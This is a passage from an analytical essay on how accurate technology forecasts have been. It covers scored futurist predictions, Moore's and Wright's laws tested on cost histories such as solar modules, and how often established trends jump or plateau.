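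Andreessen chose his list of solved problems after seeing the solutions, while Smil looked for disappointments. Smil's chapters show that innovations can fail, sometimes expensively, but neither source shows how often they do. Measuring that requires listing the candidates before the results are known, as drug companies do when they register trials and forecasters do when they publish dated predictions.

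### Scoring the forecasters

In 1967, Herman Kahn, who later helped Simon rewrite the gloomy official forecast for 2000, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002 using ratings from eight experts (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). The experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

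About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, which could mean several things. But they also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even bets, give or take a factor of five. That corresponds to chances between 17 and 83 percent, so each of the 100 innovations on the main list should have had a chance above 83 percent. Only 45 percent came true. Muehlhauser is more cautious about whether that is a bad score in itself, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to judge the same 100 items.

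In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a larger set of predictions, for both 2009 and 2019. His review of his predictions found 127 of 147 correct, or 86 percent. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate 172 predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. In one group, 42 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. In a second group, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. The predictions for 2019 did worse. When 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, just over half of the ratings were plainly "false", and unfavourable ratings outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one.

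These scores depend on decisions that have little to do with foresight. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. That gave Kurzweil one out of two, although the only interesting claim was wrong. In the 2019 exercise, volunteers were supposed to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true, according to the instructions reproduced in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. The prediction they rated most true was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Under the same instructions, a forecast of a major pandemic in 2018 would count as false or weakly false because of its date.

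Timing also makes forecasts hard to judge. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate conversations by the early 2000s. He was wrong about the date, but people use such phones now, so his forecast would still have been useful to someone planning a 40-year career in translation.

### "Fine" or poor?

Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu looked at this kind of evidence in 2022 and came to opposite conclusions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their stories, not for being right about the future. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to search their non-fiction for predictions, and used only predictions about events at least 30 years away.

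Karnofsky calculated each writer's success rate by dividing the number of correct predictions by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. He left out predictions that Arb had marked as ambiguous or near misses, and including them would change the rates.

| Writer | Unclear cases left out (Karnofsky) | Unclear cases counted as wrong | Unclear cases counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 56% |
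| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read from books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. Heinlein did badly, getting one right out of the 17 predictions that Arb considered difficult. Karnofsky calls the three writers as a group "mediocre" but not hopeless. He thinks people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right and look foolish mainly because they sounded certain.

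Luu, a software engineer, started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. He counted nearly right predictions as wrong and did not score statements that something "may" happen, because no outcome could contradict them. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 predictions right, or 7 percent, on a list that one of his business partners had cited as evidence that he was 86 percent accurate. With some doubtful cases included, his score was 7 out of 62. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent.

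Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up. He objects to the treatment of near misses and found that Arb had marked some "may well" statements as unambiguously right. He also objects to Karnofsky's use of the 2019 ratings, because adding up all the votes does not show how many predictions were true. By Luu's count, only three of the 105 statements (3 percent) had an average rating that rounds to "true". Other reasonable rules give higher success rates. Six statements (6 percent) have "true" as their median rating, and 14 (13 percent) have it as their most common rating.

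The table shows that near misses alone cannot explain the disagreement. Even if every unclear case counts as a miss, the science fiction writers' success rates are between 28 and 40 percent, several times higher than those of Luu's futurists. Most of the gap must come from which forecasters were chosen and what each scorer accepts as a prediction. Luu's rule is better for deciding whether to believe a futurist who advertises a success rate, because such people can make 500 predictions and publicise the 20 that came true. But his rule discards information, because a forecast that is ten years early can still be useful, yet it gets the same mark as a forecast of teleportation.

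Karnofsky's broader aim is to defend long-range forecasts about advanced AI. He argues that these forecasts should be at least as good as those of the science fiction writers, who were mostly guessing, because modern forecasters gather evidence and state probabilities. Luu replies that a stated probability is no better than the guesses behind it. In one report that Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34 to 88 percent depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu thinks the estimate of that change had little support. Luu is right that careful presentation doesn't make a weak input more reliable, but this doesn't show that the forecast was too high. He also notes that some predictors may be too pessimistic, though in a quick look at famous pessimists he found them no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, predicted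 in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

Luu's account of why forecasters fail is more useful than his percentages. Many extended a trend without examining what caused it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By contrast, Luu thinks Microsoft's executives predicted the future of the internet well in the 1990s because they understood the technology in detail. He admits that he chose them because he remembered them being right, so survivorship bias may make them look like better forecasters than they were.

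Dixon made a different mistake. In 1998 he saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper, and he was roughly right that this would continue, but he concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. A statistical forecast of the price alone would have avoided this error, because it would not have covered what people would buy.

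## How accurately can falling costs be projected?

The strongest evidence for extrapolation comes from studies of technical improvement that forecast only what a product will cost. The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer and his colleagues at Oxford have tested simple cost forecasts on dozens of products, from transistors to milk. They measured the errors and examined whether a forecaster could have known beforehand how large they would be.

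### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the rule that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, or *p*(*t*) = *p*(0)e^(*μt*), where *p*(0) is the cost today, *p*(*t*) is the cost *t* years from now, and *μ* is the drift, which is negative when the cost is falling. If *μ* is −0.10, something that costs $100 today will cost about $90 in a year, $37 in ten years and $14 in twenty.

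Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The rule comes from a study of aircraft manufacturing that Theodore Wright published in 1936. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual formula, *Y* = *aX*^*b*, where *Y* is the cost per unit once *X* units have been made, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is a negative number. The learning rate, meaning the percentage saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^*b*. If *b* is −0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the thousandth about $11.

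Moore's law projects cost from elapsed time, while Wright's law projects it from cumulative production. If every factory closed for a decade, Moore's law would still predict a lower cost at the end, but Wright's law would predict no change.

### Forecasting the past

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests how well Moore's law works by hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting method to earlier data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. It uses a random walk with drift rather than the obvious method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and extending it. In this model, the logarithm of this year's cost, *y*(*t*), equals last year's value plus the drift, *μ*, and a random shock, *n*(*t*): *y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*).

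The two methods give different forecasts after an unexpected price change. If a shortage pushes the price 20 percent above its trend, someone extending the straight line would expect the price to return to the line, while someone using the random walk would subtract the usual annual decline from the new, higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

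The estimated drift is the average of the last *m* annual changes in log cost. The intermediate values cancel out, so the estimate depends only on the first and last costs. If a product's cost fell from $100 to $60 over five years, the estimated drift is ln(0.6)/5, or about −0.10 a year, and the forecast for five years later is $36.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, new shocks will arrive every year, some pushing the cost up and others pushing it down, so they partly cancel. If each shock has variance *K*², their sum over *τ* years has variance *τK*². Second, the forecaster may have misjudged the drift, because the *m* past changes used to estimate it also contained shocks. The estimated drift has variance *K*²/*m*. Any error in it is repeated every year, so after *τ* years it is *τ* times as large and has variance *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

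Adding the two and dividing by *K*² gives a normalised squared error of *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. With *m* = 5, this is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead. Five years ahead it is 10, half from the shocks and half from the misjudged drift. Twenty years ahead it is 100, of which 80 comes from the drift. *K* is itself an estimate, and allowing for that doubles all these figures when *m* is 5 but does not change how they grow. Normalising also puts steady and erratic technologies on the same scale, so forecast errors for milk and transistors can be combined in one test.

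Farmer and Lafond ran that test on 53 technologies. For each one, they pretended to be in some past year, used only the latest six years of costs (five year-to-year changes), and forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 forecasts in all.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted until Farmer and Lafond revised the model to let each year's shock carry over partly into the next. They chose the strength of this carry-over to match the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence. But a single value fit the errors at all twenty horizons, and the errors had about the spread that the model predicts. At long horizons costs tended to be slightly higher than forecast, though up to 11 years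 ahead this bias was too small to distinguish from chance. Using more history, up to 16 annual changes, improved the forecasts, which suggests that each technology's drift was fairly stable.

The sample of 53 technologies and 6,391 forecasts is less varied than its size suggests. Long records allow many more forecasts than short ones, and based on the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, American milk alone accounts for 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. They report that giving every technology equal weight, or removing half the technologies at random, makes little difference to their results. But 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those records stop just before the 1973 oil crisis, which raised the cost of the raw material for plastics and many other chemicals.

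### A forecast made in 2013

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for the price of solar panels, which averaged $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 from 33 annual price changes.

The central forecast for 2025, twelve years ahead, is $0.82 × e^(−1.2), or about 25 cents in 2013 dollars. For the error band, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 12 + 144/33, or 16.4. Multiplying by *K*² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.61 in log cost, and the carry-over of shocks raises it to about 0.82. A 95 percent band extends almost two standard deviations each way, which here means dividing or multiplying the central forecast by five, so the band runs from 5 cents to $1.23.

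Checking this forecast requires choosing among several solar module prices. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost of 26 cents for 2023, in 2020 dollars. Chinese export prices are much lower, at 8.4 cents in February 2025 (pv magazine, *Global module prices stable-to-soft amid mixed sentiments*, 2025) and 10.8 cents in August 2026 (pv magazine, *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure*, 2026). American buyers, who also pay for delivery and import duties, were paying 33.6 cents in November 2025, according to S&P Global. The table converts these prices to 2013 dollars, using general inflation of a little under 40 percent between 2013 and 2025.

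| Year | Central forecast | 95 percent band | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | $0.23 (typical worldwide) |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 | $0.06 (Chinese exports), $0.25 (United States) |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04 to $1.21 | $0.08 (Chinese exports) |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | |

The worldwide figure, the closest match to the average prices that Farmer and Lafond started from, was about 25% below the forecast, which is a good result ten years ahead. The American price in late 2025 was almost exactly the central forecast, but this was partly luck, since tariffs had raised it. Chinese exports in 2025 were about a quarter of the forecast price, already well below the central forecast for 2030. On Farmer and Lafond's assumptions, a price that low had about a one in twenty chance.

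All the actual prices are inside the band, but twelve years ahead the band extends a factor of five in either direction. Even a forecast that modules would become 50 percent more expensive by 2025 would have been inside it. The method measures how uncertain a forecast is, and some outcomes are still unlikely. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 percent.

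Prices can also change when costs do not. Chinese export prices rose by more than 30 percent in about five weeks from mid-December 2025, which pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026) links to the removal of an export tax rebate and more expensive solar cells. In July 2026 the Chinese industry association published a standard method for calculating costs, and one of its officials hoped it would help prices reflect costs better. At that time, buyers could order modules for delivery a year later at 10.9 cents, the same as the current price, according to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). A drift of −0.10 would have made the price for later delivery a cent lower.

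### What happened to the other thirteen

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies. They wanted to study the ones that improve, so they dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline, including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity.

Their result therefore applies to technologies that have been getting cheaper, whose costs tend to keep falling, with errors of a predictable size. It cannot show that a randomly chosen technology will get cheaper. The ratio of 53 to 66 also doesn't mean that four in five technologies improve, because the database consists largely of cost records from earlier studies of experience curves, and researchers are more likely to plot these curves for products whose costs have fallen.

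The selection may also have made the errors look smaller than they would be in real use. Farmer and Lafond tested whether each technology had improved over its whole record, including the years they were forecasting. A product that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten could fail the test and drop out of the study, along with its bad forecasts. Somebody forecasting in the tenth year would not have known to leave it out.

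The method can also be useful for technologies that are getting more expensive, because the drift can be positive. Someone who applied it to American nuclear power would have forecast further cost increases, whereas expert forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

Costs are harder to project for a technology without a cost record, because its drift can't be estimated from its own history. The forecaster has to take a drift from a reference class, and rates vary widely among the 53 technologies. Carbon black, a pigment and filler for tyres, became about 1 percent cheaper each year, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57 percent a year. After ten years at those rates, a $100 product would cost $90 or 2 cents. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so a forecaster who assumes a high rate should also use a wider error band.

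Designers of fusion power plants face this problem because nobody has yet built a commercial one. The 2026 fusion costing standard applies Wright's law to components such as magnets and lasers, and treats the learning rate as a source of uncertainty in the final cost. This is sensible because small differences in the rate compound. After ten doublings of production, the cost falls to 60 percent of its starting value at a learning rate of 5 percent, and to 11 percent at a rate of 20 percent.

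### Solar, coal and nuclear power

Knowing a technology's reference class may help little in forecasting its costs. Solar and nuclear power, for example, were both new ways of making electricity in the 1950s. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and the first practical solar cells went into orbit on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958. A forecaster at the time had no cost record to tell them apart, and scientists and governments had especially high hopes for nuclear power.

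In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive over roughly the same period. Costs rose in most other countries too, although *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) cites South Korea as evidence that a country can learn to build reactors more cheaply.

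The price of coal after inflation has shown no long-term trend. It has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, and in 2015 it was about what it had been in 1890. Coal-fired power stations became cheaper to build until about 1980, but fuel makes up some 40 percent of the cost of their electricity, which limits how far the total can fall if coal doesn't get cheaper. Burning coal more efficiently would not help much either. Power stations turn about a third of its energy into electricity, so doubling that to two-thirds would halve the fuel bill only once, whereas solar modules have typically halved in cost every seven or eight years.

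Differences in drift can therefore matter more than differences in today's price. Farmer and Lafond imagined a competitor to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price, like coal's, had no trend. They calculated that solar modules would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. They did not apply this calculation to real coal plants, because the full cost of solar electricity also includes installation, finance and, increasingly, energy storage.

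### Does time or experience lower costs?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 of the 53 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it takes production into account and the comparison assumed that future production was known in advance, an advantage no real forecaster has.

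Production of most of these goods grew by a fairly steady percentage each year. Cumulative production grew even more steadily, because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. If production grows by about 10 percent a year on average, the growth of the cumulative total varies less than a quarter as much as the growth of production. Experience, measured by cumulative production, therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, so a rule based on experience gives nearly the same forecasts as one based on time.

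In the solar data, log cost fell by 0.38 for each unit increase in the logarithm of cumulative production. This means a learning rate of 23 percent, the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production. The logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a drift in log cost of −0.121 a year, which matches the estimate made directly from the cost record.

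Which rule is right doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know next year's price, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If experience lowers costs, buying more panels today makes later ones cheaper. If costs fall because of research and general progress that would have happened anyway, the subsidy doesn't make later panels cheaper. Causation can also run the other way, since people buy more of something when its price drops. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal link is not.

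Wars offer a partial test, because governments order weapons for reasons unrelated to their falling cost. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War that found higher demand did lower costs. Even there, Wright's law and a simple time trend predicted costs about equally well.

Rupert Way and colleagues relied on the causal reading in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022). They used Wright's law, with error bands like those described above, to forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen). They concluded that switching away from fossil fuels quickly would probably save trillions of dollars compared with switching slowly, because building more of these technologies sooner would make them cheaper sooner. If time alone lowers costs, much of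 that argument fails, because the technologies would become cheaper just as quickly without the faster switch.

Integrated assessment models, the usual alternative to forecasting from cost trends, are large simulations of energy, economy and climate that inform reports by the UN's climate panel. They projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by an average of 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020. None of the projections exceeded 6 percent, and the actual decline was about 15 percent a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that actual costs have mostly stayed inside the 95 percent bands of forecasts based on cost trends. Because those bands are wide, that result is less impressive than the comparison with the models.

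The models have since improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 of the models' scenarios with a trend forecast and found that 85 percent still gave higher solar costs in 2040 than the forecast's central estimate. Most of this difference disappeared when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting prices.

The two laws' projections should soon begin to diverge. If solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law projects that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for slower growth. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) puts the cost at $44 in both 2024 and 2025.

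### What counts as one technology?

Forecasters using either law must also decide what counts as the technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of onshore wind power into the turbine and everything else, mainly installation. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect it to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a single trend fitted to the total cost would miss.

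Even so, their floor is already higher than IRENA's average for new onshore wind farms, which was $33 in 2025. Differences in how the averages are calculated probably explain most of the conflict. IRENA gives more weight to countries that build more wind farms, and China, which builds the most, makes turbines for about a third of the Western price. A forecast of the global cost of wind power therefore depends on which countries' wind power goes into the average.

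A forecaster using Wright's law must also decide whose experience to count. Atouife and Jenkins worked out how much this decision matters for electrolysers. The alkaline type uses fairly cheap materials such as nickel, and chemical companies have long used similar equipment to make chlorine. The newer PEM type has a special membrane and needs platinum and iridium. Because PEM electrolysers have a short record, Atouife and Jenkins used a learning rate of 20 percent from other mass-produced equipment. They then asked what it would take to cut the price of the PEM stack, the core of the machine, from $600 to $300 per kilowatt.

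If the price falls 20 percent with each doubling of experience, halving it takes about three doublings. If PEM manufacturers learn only from making PEM electrolysers, they start with about 1 gigawatt of experience and need roughly 9. Customers would have to spend about $3 billion on stacks along the way. If all electrolysers share one experience curve, manufacturers start with about 24 gigawatts, nearly all of it alkaline equipment, and need around 200. With the same learning rate, starting price and target, customers would then have to spend about $60 billion.

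The difference is larger for more ambitious targets. Getting Western PEM stacks down to $100 per kilowatt would take about $41 billion in one case and more than $890 billion in the other. With separate curves, PEM stacks eventually become cheaper than Western alkaline ones, but with a shared curve they remain more expensive throughout the range that Atouife and Jenkins studied.

Promoters of a new technology can easily make its forecast more attractive by defining it narrowly, because a narrower definition leaves it with less experience at the start, so the next doublings arrive sooner. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts do little to guard against this, because they used technologies that already had names, boundaries and years of falling costs.

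The truth for electrolysers probably lies between the extremes, since engineers and suppliers can apply some of what they learn from one type to the other. Atouife and Jenkins recommend projecting costs under several assumptions rather than one. They add that government restrictions on trade, investment or the movement of skilled workers could leave Chinese and Western manufacturers each learning mainly from their own production.

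## When do established trends break?

Moore's law and Wright's law both assume that a technology will keep improving at the rate it has shown so far. A trend can break in three ways. Performance can jump far above the trend in a single step, the rate of progress can change and stay changed, or performance can plateau.

The official airspeed record has jumped, risen faster and stalled. From 1903 to 1955 it rose by about 16 miles per hour each year. In March 1956 a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, a gain that would have taken 19 years at the old rate. After that flight the record rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of jumps in technological trends. But the record of 2,193 miles per hour that an American SR-71 set in 1976 has stood for fifty years.

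Extending the old trend from 1955 would have given a forecast of 1,158 miles per hour for 1976, just over half the true figure. The same line gives 1,958 for 2026, which is only 11 percent too low, because the long plateau has cancelled most of the earlier surge. Extending the faster rate after 1956 would have given a forecast of about 10,000 miles per hour by now.

### Why processors stopped speeding up

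The clock speed of computer processors plateaued after 2004 for a well-understood physical reason. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 million cycles per second in 1978, and the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in late 2004, so clock speed had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would have passed 600 billion cycles per second twenty years later, but Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024 reached 6.2 billion.

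Heat ended the rise in processor clock speeds. The power a chip uses is roughly proportional to its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, and used the power this saved to run the clock faster. By the early 2000s the voltage was so low that reducing it much further made transistors leak current even when they were switched off. After that, raising the clock speed made the chip hotter, and a desktop computer can only remove a limited amount of heat.

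Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. In 2004, the trends in clock speed and transistor count had both looked reliable for decades. A forecaster could have predicted which would continue only by knowing why each had held, and in particular that increases in clock speed depended on lowering the voltage, which could not fall forever.

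Plateaus can also come from a lack of buyers. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, completed in the late 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the lead researcher's account of the AI Impacts findings, reports that the ship's owners apparently never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

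### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump, because people disagree about whether artificial intelligence will. Its researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives, ships and superconductors. They measured each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the machine is a 95-year discontinuity.

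The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, the strength of explosives per unit of weight rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. If the earlier growth was exponential, strength doubled about every 500 years, and the jump to nuclear weapons was 11 doublings, or some 5,500 years of progress. AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years from its fuller data. If the growth was linear, the jump represents three million years of progress. Similarly, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve that fits those ships better.

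Whether a trend breaks also depends on how progress is measured. Until 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. The first telegraph cable could send 98 words in 16 hours. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked. When AI Impacts measured telecommunications by how much information a link could carry and how far, it found no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015. Similarly, nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

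AI Impacts counted a discontinuity as robust only if it judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation. Ten events met this standard and also each represented more than a century of earlier progress. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, both transatlantic cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump.

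That percentage is a rough upper bound on how common large jumps are, because AI Impacts began by looking for inventions that seemed abrupt and then found trends to go with them. A random sample of trends would presumably contain fewer. The bound is rough because some of the records were short, and jumps could have happened outside the period they covered. The frequency per year is more useful for forecasting. The trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, which implies about a 3 percent chance of one during a 30-year forecast. This could be too high because of how the trends were chosen, or too low for modern technology because several of the records include long stretches of ancient history when little changed.

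Many famous breakthroughs did not put progress ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths that far ahead. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current boom in AI, did not do so for image recognition either, though there were only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. From 1984 to 2018, the best chess programs improved without a ten-year jump.

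### Could anyone have seen the jumps coming?

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that didn't show up in the chosen measure until it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved every year after 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, their average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner.

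The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can only cross the Atlantic if it starts out fast enough. Grace puts the minimum at about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft in 1957. Anyone who followed the range of rockets in the early 1950s could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as a rocket could reach the other side.

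The atomic bomb would have been much harder to predict from any trend in explosives, because it released nuclear energy, which no earlier explosive had used. Physicists discovered fission only in the late 1930s, and the United States then spent the equivalent of about $23 billion to exploit it. The warning signs appeared in physics journals, which someone tracking the strength of explosives would have had no reason to read.

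A lasting change in a trend's rate causes larger forecast errors than a one-time jump. A forecaster who always starts from the latest value, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs, misses a jump once and then continues from the new level. If the rate has changed, the error grows every year until the forecaster notices. Both kinds of break happened with superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct had risen by 0.41 degrees a year since 1911, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity at much more than 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 and 1987, researchers found a new family of ceramic superconductors, one of which worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero. The jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then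 rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The rate also changed for book production in Western Europe, which doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

### Uneven parts and smooth averages

Progress in individual products can be uneven without jumps this large. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of two large distributors. For each capability, such as memory chip speed, they recorded the performance of the top 1 percent of each year's new products and tracked the best level reached so far. They counted a year as an advance if that level rose by more than about 26 percent.

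In the 29 capabilities examined most closely, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, on average 79.3 percent of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in the first year. At a constant growth rate, a third would have come in that year.

Part of this contrast arises because M'Hamdi and Jeong chose only periods that began with a large gain. They also warn that gaps in the catalogues can make several years of progress look like a single year's. The figure does not show that a special mechanism bunches progress together. In their wider sample of 204 capabilities, about 11 percent of years contained an advance. If advances of equal size fell at random in 11 percent of years and nothing improved in between, the first year's share would average about 89 percent, which is higher than the share they found.

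M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict the advances. Their basic model used only the history of each capability. A second model added twenty facts about the products on sale, including how many manufacturers competed and how quickly typical products improved. In hindcasts for 2005 to 2023, the extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 years. When the second model put the chance of an advance at 20 to 30 percent, an advance followed only about 11 percent of the time. The catalogues did not include sales or transaction prices, so other market data might improve the forecasts.

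All this is compatible with the smooth trends of the previous section. Suppose a component's performance doubles in one year out of six, on average, and does not change in the other five. Its long-run growth is about 12 percent a year, and after 30 years it will typically be about 32 times better. But a forecast of 12 percent growth for next year will be wrong, because performance will either double or stay the same.

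If a hundred such components double at unrelated times, between 13 and 20 of them will double in most years, and their average will grow by between 9 and 15 percent. A product made of many parts can therefore get better or cheaper quite smoothly even though each part improves in steps. The steps don't average out when a common cause affects the parts together. For example, the same limit on voltage held back the clock speed of every manufacturer's processors at about the same time.

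Improvements in the best products may also take a long time to reach ordinary ones. For the typical capability that M'Hamdi and Jeong studied, only 1.46 percent of recorded products came within 25 percent of the best level reached by their year of release.

### Two curves that start alike

Plateaus are hard to predict because growth towards a limit can at first look like growth without one. The usual model of limited growth is the logistic, or S-shaped, curve, *y* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *L* is the ceiling, *r* sets how fast *y* grows and *t*₀ is the inflection point. At *t*₀, *y* reaches half of *L* and its yearly gains start to shrink. Long before then, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so *y* grows almost exponentially at rate *r*.

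The table compares an exponential curve that doubles every year with two S-shaped curves that have the same starting value and initial pace.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,681 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 91,293 |

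Suppose a technology could follow any of three growth curves, one with no limit and two S-curves that level off at different limits. After five years the three curves are within 3 percent of one another. If the measurements have errors of 10 percent, no statistical test on those five years can reliably pick the right curve, yet the highest forecast for year 20 is a thousand times the lowest. The forecasts from the two S-curves differ by a factor of about 90, so even somebody who is sure that a limit exists cannot estimate it from the early data.

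### The length of tasks that AI can complete

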